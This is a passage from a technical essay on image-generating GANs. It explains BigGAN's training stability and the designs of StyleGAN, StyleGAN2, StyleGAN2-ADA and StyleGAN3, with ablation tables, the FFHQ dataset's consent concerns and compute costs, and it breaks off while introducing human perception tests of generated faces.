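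Training on JFT-300M may have been stable because the discriminator had far less opportunity to memorise individual images. With one batch of real photographs per step, a run of 165,000 steps goes through ImageNet about 260 times. A participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that 500,000 steps would cover JFT-300M only about 3.4 times. If memorisation leads to collapse, a larger dataset should prevent it. But Brock and colleagues published no memorisation test for JFT-300M, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

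The essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* calls this the most exciting finding of the BigGAN paper, and more important than its record scores. It argues that instability results from models and datasets that are too small, and that researchers who cited BigGAN as proof of GANs' instability overlooked half of the paper's evidence. In 2020 the essay's author and other members of Tensorfork, an informal group of engineers, trained BigGAN on about 110 million images from several collections, and training was again stable.

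Tensorfork's result is weaker support than DeepMind's. Its code contained an error that reduced image quality, and the group stopped long before the model had finished learning, whereas BigGAN's collapses on ImageNet came after it had learned to make good images. DeepMind's result is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one team using data that outsiders couldn't obtain. In 2023, *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* still gave instability as the reason larger GANs needed careful tuning, and asked whether GANs had reached a plateau or could benefit from the data and computing power then going to other kinds of image generator.

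## StyleGAN, 2018, and control over the image at each scale

BigGAN improved on its predecessors largely through wider layers and bigger batches. StyleGAN, from December 2018, was hardly larger than ProGAN, with 26.2 million generator parameters against 23.1 million. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed how the latent code enters the generator. ProGAN's generator receives the code only at its first layer, while StyleGAN's uses it at every layer, so a user can change a face's pose and keep its colouring, or the reverse. StyleGAN kept ProGAN's discriminator design.

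### From latent code to face

The generator has two parts: a mapping network, which turns the latent code into a second code, and a synthesis network, which draws the image. Making one face takes these steps:

1. Draw a latent code z of 512 random numbers.
2. Pass z through the mapping network's eight fully connected layers. The result is the intermediate code w, also 512 numbers.
3. Start the synthesis network from a 4 × 4 grid with 512 features at each position. Training sets these 8,192 numbers, and afterwards they are the same for every image.
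4. Apply a convolution, add random noise, and rescale each feature according to the layer's style, which the network computes from w.
5. Continue through 18 layers, two at each width from 4 to 1,024 pixels, and convert the last layer's features into colours.

At first, Karras and colleagues also fed the latent code into the first layer, as usual. To their surprise, this input was unnecessary, so they replaced it with the constant grid. All differences between faces therefore come from the styles and the noise.

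The rescaling in step 4 is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN):

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is the map of feature i, meaning its values at every position in the image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values. The style y consists of a scale y_s and a bias y_b for each feature, so a layer with 512 features has 1,024 style numbers. Suppose half the values in a map are 1 and half are 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalizing turns them into −1 and 1. A scale of 5 and a bias of 10 then turn those into 5 and 15. Values of 100 and 300 would also become 5 and 15, because AdaIN keeps the pattern in the map but discards its previous mean and standard deviation. Each style therefore controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it, which is why changing the styles of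 a few layers affects only some aspects of the face.

The technique comes from style transfer, in which software redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. StyleGAN computes the scales and biases from w instead of from an example picture. Each scale and bias is the same at every position in the image, so they suit properties of the whole image, such as pose and lighting.

Noise supplies the details whose exact position doesn't matter, such as single hairs, freckles and pores. A traditional generator gets no random numbers after its first layer, so it has to derive these details from earlier features. That uses up capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. At each layer, StyleGAN adds one fresh grid of random numbers to all the features, at a strength learned for each. When Karras and colleagues kept w fixed and redrew the noise, individual hairs moved but the person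 and pose stayed the same. Without noise, the faces had a flat, "painterly" look. Noise in the layers up to 32 pixels produced large curls of hair, and noise in the later layers produced fine curls and skin pores.

The design allows the network to use noise to set the pose. But the noise is independent at each pixel, so different parts of the face would get conflicting poses, and the discriminator would penalise the result. The separation is not always complete, since in a generator trained on cats the noise also moved the paws.

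### Style mixing

Since each layer has its own style, a user can compute w for two faces, use one code for some layers and the other code for the rest. Karras and colleagues copied styles from a second face into a first and found that the effect depended on the resolution of the layers:

| Layers | Taken from the second face | Kept from the first face |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (4–8 pixels) | Pose, general hair style, face shape, eyeglasses | Colours, lighting, finer facial features |
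| Middle (16–32 pixels) | Smaller facial features, details of the hair style, eyes open or closed | Pose, general face shape, eyeglasses |
| Fine (64–1,024 pixels) | Colour scheme and fine texture | Nearly everything else |

In a generator trained on bedrooms, coarse styles set the camera's viewpoint, middle styles determined the furniture, and fine styles set the colours and the details of materials. The network learned to do this without labels for any of these properties.

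To make mixing work better, Karras and colleagues generated 90% of the images during training from two latent codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer, so that the network couldn't rely on neighbouring styles matching. This had almost no effect on the FID of images made from one code, but lowered it from 8.22 to 5.11 for images mixed from two codes and from 17.41 to 9.03 for images mixed from four. Mixed faces were still worse than unmixed ones, which scored 4.40.

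Later work suggests that this training is helpful but not essential. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) found that a later StyleGAN mixed styles quite reliably without it. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) mixed styles in BigGAN without retraining it, by giving different latent codes to different layers, but described the results as "more entangled" than StyleGAN's. BigGAN already fed its latent code to many layers, so that design was probably the important step.

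### Why w can be less entangled than z

A latent space is disentangled if each property of the image, such as age or hair length, has its own straight direction, and moving along that direction changes only that property. Karras and colleagues argued that z can't fully achieve this, using an example with two properties, masculinity and hair length, where the training photographs include no long-haired men.

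The numbers in z come from a fixed normal distribution, which has no gaps. If one direction in z controlled masculinity and a perpendicular one controlled hair length, the two would vary independently. If half of all codes gave men and half gave long hair, a quarter would give long-haired men, and the discriminator would reject them because the training photographs include none. The generator therefore distorts the mapping from z to the image until no region of z produces that combination. Moving in a straight line through z then changes several properties at once.

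Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can do the bending itself. It can leave one corner of w empty while masculinity and hair length still vary along straight directions in the rest. This means w can be less entangled, though not that it must be. Karras and colleagues expected training to make it so, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code.

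Experiments on StyleGAN2, the 2019 successor, partly confirm this. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and measured how close each number in a code came to affecting only one attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the styles 0.75. Changing one number in w usually still affected several attributes, because each number feeds the styles of whole layers. Single style numbers could be very specific, with separate ones controlling an ear's visibility, its shape and whether it has an earring.

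The missing combinations remained unavailable, however. When Härkönen and colleagues tried to make a StyleGAN2 face both masculine and a child, the edit failed, and a control that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children. These results fit the argument that if the mapping network never produces vectors in a region of w, the synthesis network is not trained to generate the corresponding faces.

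### Perceptual path length

Karras and colleagues tested w with a measure of their own, perceptual path length. A straight path between two codes should turn one face gradually into the other. In an entangled space the image changes more than it needs to along the way, and features that neither face has may appear in the middle. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw two latent codes, convert them to w₁ and w₂, and choose a random point t between them.
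2. Generate the image at that point and another a tiny step further on, with ε = 0.0001.
3. Measure how different the two images look, using a distance d based on a classifier's features and fitted to human judgements of similarity.
4. Divide by ε² and average over 100,000 such pairs.

In symbols,

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\Big(g\big(\text{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t)\big),\; g\big(\text{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t+\epsilon)\big)\Big)\right]$$

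where g is the synthesis network and lerp gives a point on the straight line between the codes. The distance d grows with the square of the step, so dividing by ε² removes the effect of the step's size. For a traditional generator, the path runs between two z codes along an arc. A lower value means a smoother path.

The second measure, separability, tests whether a flat boundary can divide the codes by attribute, with men on one side and women on the other, for example. It adds up the information that the boundary fails to provide about each of 40 attributes and takes the exponential of the total, so 1 would be perfect. The results on FFHQ, Nvidia's new set of faces, were:

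| Generator | Code | Path length | Path length, endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | w | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Styles, no noise | w | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Styles and noise | w | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| Styles, noise and mixing (final version) | w | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The endpoints have a separate column because the mapping network may never produce a point halfway between two w codes, and the synthesis network makes poor images from such points.

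Styles and noise together cut the path length from 412.0 to 200.5. Styles without noise made it slightly longer, probably because w must then determine the position of every hair, so a small step in w moves many of them. Karras and colleagues did not report a traditional generator with noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on combining noise with styles. Training with mixed codes lengthened the path again, possibly because mixing makes it harder for w to encode features that span several scales. The final generator's path was still 43% shorter than the traditional one's.

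Separability improved even without noise. Because the score is an exponential, its drop from 10.78 to 3.79 looks larger than the underlying 44% fall in total missing information. The mapping network also helped the traditional generator, but it made z far more entangled, with a path length of 896.2 and a separability of 170.29.

ProGAN was already more controllable than its score suggests. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found flat boundaries in its latent space that correctly sorted over 95% of clear-cut faces by pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. Moving a face's latent code across a boundary changed that attribute. In StyleGAN, small edits worked about equally well in z and w, but w was better for large ones. For example, turning a head a long way in z also changed the skin colour. Age and eyeglasses remained entangled in both spaces. *Gradient-Guided Exploration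 of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) reports no significant difference in image quality between searching z and w for iris images, though searches in w reached the desired attribute faster.

### Truncation in w

BigGAN's truncation redraws any extreme number in the latent code. StyleGAN instead moves w towards its average:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

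The average code w̄ comes from mapping many random z codes, and ψ sets how much of the difference from it remains. If one number in w is 3 and its average is 1, a ψ of 0.7 gives 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that precision was high and recall was zero at ψ = 0, and that precision fell and recall rose as ψ increased. Negative values of ψ produce an "anti-face", which often has the opposite viewpoint, age, hair length or gender.

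Truncation in w worked reliably without the orthogonal regularisation that many BigGAN models needed, and it could be limited to some layers. For their page of sample faces, Karras and colleagues used ψ = 0.7 in the layers up to 32 pixels and did not truncate the layers that control finer detail. They did not select the best faces for that page, but truncation had already removed the most extreme ones. They calculated all their FIDs without truncation, so the scores are for a more varied and less polished set of faces than the printed samples.

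### The FFHQ faces

Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) contains 70,000 faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, more than twice as many as CelebA-HQ. Karras and colleagues collected photographs with permissive licences from Flickr and used software to align and crop the faces. Automatic filters discarded unsuitable images, and paid online workers removed the occasional statue, painting or photograph of a photograph. The set covers a much wider range of ages, ethnic groups and backgrounds than CelebA-HQ, and includes more hats and glasses. According to Nvidia's *ffhq dataset* page, it inherits the biases of Flickr.

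The new training data, FFHQ, account for some of the visible difference between ProGAN's faces and StyleGAN's. Shen and colleagues found that StyleGAN could generate good profile views, and could generate children when a face was edited to look younger. ProGAN could do neither, and they attributed the difference to FFHQ's greater variety. FFHQ also has a correlation between smiling and gender that CelebA-HQ lacks.

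A photographer can license a picture permissively without the consent of the person in it. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, traced the faces to 67,646 photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts and objected that neither photographers nor subjects had explicitly agreed. By August 2023, users had deleted or hidden 7,734 of the photographs on Flickr, but the faces were still in the dataset. Nvidia has a removal procedure, but people must find their own photographs and write to the company.

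### What lowered the FID

Karras and colleagues started from ProGAN and added their changes one group at a time:

| Configuration | FFHQ: FID | Change | CelebA-HQ: FID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 8.04 | – | 7.79 | – |
| + tuning | 5.25 | −2.79 | 6.11 | −1.68 |
| + mapping network and styles | 4.85 | −0.40 | 5.34 | −0.77 |
| + constant grid as input | 4.88 | +0.03 | 5.07 | −0.27 |
| + noise | 4.42 | −0.46 | 5.06 | −0.01 |
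| + mixing during training | 4.40 | −0.02 | 5.17 | +0.11 |

On FFHQ, the FID fell by 3.64 points, and 2.79 of those (about 77%) came from tuning, before the generator had a mapping network, styles or noise. On CelebA-HQ, tuning accounted for 1.68 of the 2.62 points (64%).

"Tuning" covered several changes. Both networks resized images with smooth interpolation instead of repeating pixels, and growing started at 8 × 8 pixels instead of 4 × 4. On FFHQ, Karras and colleagues also replaced the WGAN-GP loss with the non-saturating loss and R1. With R1, the FID kept falling for much longer, so they extended training from 12 million images to 25 million. They kept WGAN-GP for CelebA-HQ, which may be why tuning helped less there. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

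Measuring improvement in FID points favours changes added earlier, because a higher FID has more room to fall. On FFHQ, tuning reduced the score by 35%, and the style-based design reduced the remaining score by 16%. On CelebA-HQ, the reductions were 22% and 15%. Measured proportionally, tuning still accounts for most of the improvement, about 71% on FFHQ and 59% on CelebA-HQ. Adding the changes in a different order might also have given a different split, for instance if styles and R1 work better together.

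The 16% gain is close to the 14% change in FID that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw between consecutive iterations of one network. Karras and colleagues reduced the effect of this fluctuation by reporting each run's lowest score, and the gain appeared on both datasets, so it is probably real. The changes of 0.02 or 0.03 points are too small to mean anything.

Training the final version took about a week on eight V100 processors, or 56 processor-days, compared with 32 for ProGAN. Synced (2019) reported Nvidia's estimate of five weeks on a single V100.

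### Was the traditional generator "in every way inferior"?

Karras and colleagues concluded that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior" to a style-based one. Their measurements support this much better for control than for image quality. ProGAN had no comparable way to combine the pose of one face with the colours of another, and the final StyleGAN had a much smoother and more separable latent space. But StyleGAN's design lowered the FID by only about 16%, and adding just the mapping network to the traditional generator achieved nearly half of that gain, lowering the FID from 5.25 to 4.87.

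FID may understate how much better the images looked. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found that among generators with the same FID, precision and recall, those with shorter path lengths tended to make better images, with more coherent shapes. They argued that the scores did not reflect this difference because the classifiers used to compute them respond more to texture than to shape. They also traced StyleGAN's droplet-like blemishes to AdaIN, a part of the style-based design.

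The 2018 conclusion also relied on parallel work at Google Brain. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *On Self Modulation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the latent code to set the scales and biases of every layer, without an intermediate code or noise inputs. Across two losses, two network designs and four datasets, this improved the FID in 124 of 144 comparisons with identical settings. With the best settings for each method, it improved the FID by 4% to 33% in 30 of 32 cases and made it 14% and 25% worse in the other two, both on bedroom images. This is good evidence that using the code at every layer usually helps, but not that the older design is worse in every respect.

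R3GAN provided a stricter test in 2025, because Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 without its mapping network, styles, noise and several training aids. Removing these made the FID much worse than StyleGAN2's 7.52, but the new loss and newer network designs more than made up for it, with about the same number of parameters. With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78. A traditional generator can therefore make better images by this measure, though R3GAN benefited from network designs that didn't exist in 2018. Huang and colleagues noted that adjusting layers with the latent code had improved FID in earlier work and might improve R3GAN too. They also said their generator was unsuitable for image editing as it stood, because it had no features for disentangled control.

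## StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, 2019 to 2021, and the removal of visible flaws

StyleGAN's faces looked real at a glance, but many had flaws that viewers could learn to spot. *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, a guide on the website Which Face Is Real?, lists crooked glasses, unmatched earrings, odd teeth and chaotic backgrounds. Its first entry is a shiny blob that looks like a water splotch on an old photographic print, often where the hair meets the background. Between 2019 and 2021, the Nvidia team behind StyleGAN traced the blobs and some other flaws to particular parts of the generator and its training and redesigned those parts, though the most visible repairs hardly changed the FID.

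### Droplets and weight demodulation

Karras and colleagues examined the generator's internal feature maps and found the blobs, or droplets, in nearly every image, even when none was visible in the finished face. The droplet started at about 64 × 64 pixels, appeared in every map from there on, and became stronger at higher resolutions. In perhaps one image in a thousand no droplet formed, and those images were badly corrupted, so the generator evidently depended on it.

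Karras and colleagues hypothesised that the droplets came from adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which rescales each feature map separately and so discards its strength relative to the others. By producing a droplet, a single large spike in a map, the generator could still control the strength of the rest of that map. For example, in an evenly mixed map of 1s and 3s, AdaIN leaves the two values 2 apart. If one position in a 64 × 64 map of this kind has the value 1,000 instead, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 15.6, and the ordinary values end up only 0.13 apart. In support of the hypothesis, the droplets disappeared completely when the researchers removed the normalisation.

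Removing the normalisation and putting nothing in its place would have lowered the FID slightly, but users would have lost the ability to mix styles. A style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and later layers can't work with the result unless something corrects it. The replacement, weight demodulation, makes the correction in the convolution's weights:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} \left(w'_{ijk}\right)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

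Here w_ijk is the weight connecting input feature i to output feature j at position k of the convolution's small window, s_i is the scale that the style sets for feature i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output feature combines two inputs with weights 3 and 4. If both scales are 1, the normalized weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the scales are 10 and 1, scaling changes the weights to 30 and 4, and normalizing then reduces them to about 0.99 and 0.13, so the style changes the mixture of inputs but not the overall strength.

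The division depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike in the map no longer affects it. The division restores the standard strength on average, assuming the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. This weaker correction was enough to preserve style mixing, and the droplets vanished. On FFHQ, the FID fell from 4.40 to 4.39.

### Path length regularisation

Among generators with the same FID, those with shorter perceptual path lengths tended to draw more coherent shapes. Two cat generators both had an FID of 8.53, but the one with a path length of 387 drew recognisably cat-shaped animals more often than the one with 924. Karras and colleagues suggested that because the discriminator penalises broken images, the generator improves most quickly by stretching the regions of latent space that produce good ones. This would squeeze the bad images into small regions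 where the picture changes rapidly, and the accumulating distortions would interfere with later training.

A cost that simply rewarded short paths would push the generator towards producing one unchanging image. Path length regularisation rewards evenness instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^{\top} y \rVert - a\right)^2$$

J_w lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the intermediate code w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the lengths ‖J_wᵀy‖. The penalty is lowest when a step of a given size in w changes the image equally in every direction and from every starting point. If equal steps in two directions change the image by 3 and by 1, and a is 2, the penalties are (3 − 2)² = 1 and (1 − 2)² = 1. If both steps change it by 2, the penalty is 0.

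This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers applied it only once every eight training steps. They also found that they could apply R1, the gradient penalty on the discriminator, only once every 16 steps without harm. On FFHQ, the new penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and left the FID almost unchanged. On car photographs, which vary more, the path length fell by a third, but the FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43.

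A smoother generator also makes it easier to find the input code that reproduces a given picture. With StyleGAN2, this search reproduced the network's own images almost perfectly but left clear differences for real photographs, so someone with a copy of the network could identify it as the source of a fake. The search was unreliable with the original StyleGAN.

### Stuck teeth and the end of progressive growing

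In StyleGAN's videos, teeth stayed aligned with the camera while the head turned, and eyes stuck in place before jumping to a new position. Karras and colleagues attributed this to progressive growing. Each resolution temporarily serves as the final output, so its layers learn to produce the finest detail their grid can hold. The researchers thought this left too much fine detail in the middle layers of the finished network and tied features to particular pixels.

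BigGAN had already done without growing at 512 pixels, and the Nvidia researchers looked for network designs that would let them drop it too. They tested two alternatives to the original layout. With output skips, the generator makes a colour picture at every resolution, enlarges them all to full size and adds them up, which simplifies the design of Karnewar and Wang. In a residual network, each block adds its result to a copy of its input. These are five of the nine combinations they trained on FFHQ without growing:

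| Generator | Discriminator | FID | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.32 | 265 |
| Output skips | Original | 4.33 | 169 |
| Original | Residual | 3.58 | 269 |
| Output skips | Residual | 3.31 | 125 |
| Residual | Residual | 3.79 | 243 |

The last version with progressive growing had an FID of 4.34 and a path length of 122.5. Removing growing without changing the networks therefore left the FID about the same but more than doubled the path length. The drop in FID to 3.31 came mostly from the residual discriminator, while output skips in the generator restored the smoothness that growing had provided. StyleGAN2 uses both, although on cars a residual generator with a residual discriminator had a better FID, 2.66 against 3.19.

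### Sharpened 512-pixel images

Output skips also let the researchers measure how much each resolution contributed to the picture. Low resolutions dominated early in training, and the emphasis then shifted to higher ones, much as in progressive growing but without a schedule. The researchers expected the 1,024-pixel layers to dominate by the end, but those layers didn't. On inspection, the faces looked like sharpened 512-pixel images and lacked some of the pixel-level detail in the photographs.

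Karras and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small. They doubled the number of feature maps in the layers with resolutions from 64 to 1,024 pixels, which increased the generator's parameters from 25 million to 30 million. The highest-resolution layers then contributed much more to the image, and the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84. Earlier "1,024-pixel" faces may have had the same limitation, since ProGAN's last block had only about 7,000 parameters. An image's size in pixels is therefore only an upper limit on the detail a generator has learned.

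The full FFHQ ablation was:

| Configuration | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| + weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| + less frequent regularisation | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| + path length regularisation | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| + new network designs, no growing | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
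| + larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
| StyleGAN with larger networks | 3.98 | 199.2 | 0.716 | 0.422 |

These path lengths cover the whole image, whereas the 2018 figures covered a central crop. About two-thirds of the fall in FID came with the new designs and most of the rest with the larger networks. Larger networks alone lowered the old StyleGAN's FID only to 3.98.

Precision fell from 0.721 in StyleGAN to 0.689 in StyleGAN2, while recall rose from 0.399 to 0.492. By these measures, StyleGAN2 covered more of the variety in real faces, but slightly fewer of its images resembled real ones, even though the droplets were gone. Karras and colleagues considered the tradeoff worthwhile because truncation can convert recall into precision but not precision into recall.

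### StyleGAN2-ADA and small datasets

FFHQ has 70,000 faces, far more images than most users could collect of another subject. With a small training set, the discriminator memorises the images and its gradient stops being useful. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) showed this by training StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ. Every run began the same way, but the FID eventually started to rise, sooner with fewer photographs. Meanwhile, the discriminator scored real photographs held back from training more and more like generated ones.

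The standard remedy in machine learning is augmentation, which adds rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the training images. But a GAN trained on rotated photographs learns to generate rotated pictures. StyleGAN2-ADA avoids this "leak" by randomly changing every image, real or generated, before it reaches the discriminator, which therefore does not need clean photographs. It applies these changes when training the generator as well.

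This works if the altered images still reveal what the originals were like as a group. Suppose the change is a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. If every image is rotated this way, a quarter end up in each position, and a set of upright faces looks the same as a set of sideways ones. If only 80% of images are, 40% of upright faces stay upright and 20% end up in each other position. A generator that made sideways faces would produce a different pattern, which the discriminator could penalise. In tests, the generated faces always had the correct orientation when the probability of applying the rotation stayed below about 85%.

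The best probability, p, depends on the dataset and changes during training, so the system adjusts it automatically ("ADA" stands for adaptive discriminator augmentation). It monitors

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}(D_{\text{train}})\right]$$

where D_train is the discriminator's raw score for a training photograph, positive for "real". A value of 0 indicates no overfitting and 1 complete overfitting. The target is 0.6, which corresponds to positive scores for 80% of the photographs and negative ones for 20%. Every four batches, p rises a little if r_t is above the target and falls if it is below.

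The FIDs below for FFHQ subsets come from *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022), and the others from Karras and colleagues. All the networks started from random weights:

| Training set | Images | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ subset | 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| FFHQ subset | 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
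| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dog faces | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Cat faces | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 |

FID is a poor measure for the smallest training sets. A program that copied 1,000 FFHQ photographs would get about the same FID as StyleGAN2-ADA trained on them. The researchers therefore also used the kernel inception distance, which doesn't have FID's bias on small samples. For the museum faces, this distance fell from 35.66 to 2.41 (both multiplied by 1,000), so the improvement was real. But with 140,000 images, counting mirrored copies, every kind of augmentation made the results worse.

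On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, StyleGAN2-ADA lowered the record FID from 5.59 to 2.42. Adaptive augmentation lowered StyleGAN2's score from 6.96 to 3.49, and tuning lowered it further to 2.42. This tuning included removing path length regularisation and the discriminator's residual connections, both of which Karras and colleagues considered highly beneficial on large images. They found this "somewhat alarming", since many conclusions about GANs rested on CIFAR-10. Three other groups independently discovered the core idea, augmenting the images shown to the discriminator, at about the same time.

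Comparing FID scores between papers also requires care. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports an FID of 5.30 for a StyleGAN2-ADA face generator that Nvidia had scored at 4.30. The difference came entirely from the filter used to shrink the real photographs to 256 pixels.

### StyleGAN3 and details that move with the face

StyleGAN2 still had a subtler flaw. When a generated head or animal moved, much of the hair and fur stayed at the same pixels while the shape moved underneath. Karras and colleagues called this texture sticking. Fine details should get their positions from the larger features they belong to, but the researchers found three other sources of information about position: the image borders, the random noise added at each layer, and aliasing.

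Aliasing is the false pattern that appears when a grid is too coarse for the detail on it. Four evenly spaced pixels record a wave of three cycles as 1, 0, −1, 0, the same numbers they record for a wave of one cycle. A grid s pixels wide can hold only waves of up to s/2 cycles. Some aliasing in the generator comes from imperfect enlargement, which leaves faint traces of the old pixel grid. The rest comes from the simple function that each layer applies to every value separately, which creates corners too sharp for the grid to represent. Training amplifies even slight aliasing, and the layers combine it into textures fixed to the screen.

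StyleGAN3 treats each feature map as a continuous picture that the pixels merely record. After the layer's function σ, it applies a filter ψ_s that removes any detail too fine for the grid:

$$f(z) = \psi_s * \sigma(z)$$

Here z is the continuous picture and ∗ means convolution. In practice, the generator doubles the resolution of the features, applies σ, filters the result and reduces the resolution again. StyleGAN3 also improved the upsampling filters, removed the noise inputs, and added a margin around the picture to keep the borders from affecting it. It replaced StyleGAN's constant 4 × 4 grid with smooth waves, which can be shifted by a fraction of a pixel.

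These changes followed from theory, and some of them initially hurt the scores. In tests on unaligned faces at 256 pixels, the new borders and filters raised the FID from 5.21 to 6.35. Stronger filtering in all but the finest layers then lowered it to 4.78. There are two versions of the final generator, StyleGAN3-T for shifts and StyleGAN3-R for shifts and rotations. On FFHQ at full size, the results were:

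| Generator | FID | Shift accuracy (dB) | Rotation accuracy (dB) | Parameters (millions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (with wave input) | 2.70 | 13.58 | 10.22 | 30.0 | 1,106 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 2.79 | 61.21 | 13.82 | 22.3 | 1,576 |
| StyleGAN3-R | 3.07 | 64.76 | 46.62 | 15.8 | 2,248 |

Shift accuracy compares the picture made from a shifted input with the original output shifted by the same amount. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, 13.58 decibels means a typical error of 0.42, and 61.21 means 0.0017. The FID became slightly worse, but it scores still images and can't measure how details move.

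StyleGAN3 also dropped several parts of StyleGAN2, including output skips and path length regularisation. Path length regularisation penalises changes in the image as the code changes, which encourages texture to stay in the same place. Restoring it raised StyleGAN3-T's FID from 4.62 to 5.00 in the 256-pixel tests. According to *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), the first two layers of StyleGAN3 practically determine the position and rotation of the whole picture, and a user can move or rotate it by transforming the input waves.

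Teeth still did not move correctly when a head turned. The researchers suspected that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, favoured images with front teeth at certain pixels. Progressive growing was therefore probably not the only cause of the stuck teeth in 2018.

### The cost of finding the repairs

The final StyleGAN2 face model took nine days to train on eight V100 processors and used 0.68 megawatt hours (MWh) of electricity. The project as a whole used 132 MWh, nearly 200 times as much, and about 51 years of computing on a single processor. Karras and colleagues published the breakdown:

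| Activity | Single-GPU years | Electricity (MWh) | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial exploration | 20.25 | 58.94 | 45% |
| Exploration for the paper | 13.71 | 31.49 | 24% |
| Final FFHQ model | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.5% |
| Other runs in the paper | 7.20 | 16.77 | 13% |
| Runs left out of the paper | 4.73 | 12.08 | 9% |
| Video and figures | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.6% |
| Public release | 4.62 | 10.82 | 8% |

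Finding the design for each face generator took far more compute than the final training run. The final runs took 32 processor-days for ProGAN, 56 for StyleGAN and 72 for StyleGAN2, a little more than a doubling in two years, but these figures measure only the compute needed to repeat a result once the design is known. Without comparable totals for the whole ProGAN and StyleGAN projects, nobody can tell from the final runs whether each improvement was becoming harder to find. The later projects used more energy than StyleGAN2's, with 325 MWh over 3,387 training runs for StyleGAN2-ADA and 225 MWh for StyleGAN3.

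The share of development computing that goes to final training runs varies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs of released models. That is 20 times StyleGAN2's share, although Epoch AI's estimate combines many models over a year, while Nvidia's figure covers one network in one project. Epoch AI concludes that a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. Nvidia published StyleGAN2's code and trained networks, so anyone could train the design on a new dataset using about 0.68 MWh of electricity.

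## Whether people could tell generated faces from real ones

Nvidia's repairs to StyleGAN removed flaws that people could see, yet some of the repairs barely changed the FID. The direct way to test whether generated faces look photorealistic is to mix them with photographs and ask people which are which. Anyone who guesses will get about half of them right. In such experiments, screened viewers recognised most full-size faces from the first StyleGAN as generated, while ordinary viewers did no better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2. The experiments also differed in how researchers chose the viewers and the images, which probably makes the improvement from the first generator to the second look larger than it was.

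### HYPE and the first StyleGAN

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) built a standard test from methods psychologists use to study perception. They recruited 930 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used 30 for each run. To pass a screening round, workers had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the generated ones. They then earned two cents for every correct answer, which gave them a reason to look closely.

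The test has a timed and an untimed version. In the timed version, each image appears briefly, for half a second at the start, and distorted images then flash up to wipe out any afterimage. The exposure gets shorter when the viewer answers correctly and longer after mistakes, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. The score is roughly the shortest exposure at which the viewer can still tell real from generated. In the untimed version, the viewer judges 50 real and 50 generated images at leisure, and the score is the share misjudged, with 50% equal to guessing. The results for faces were:

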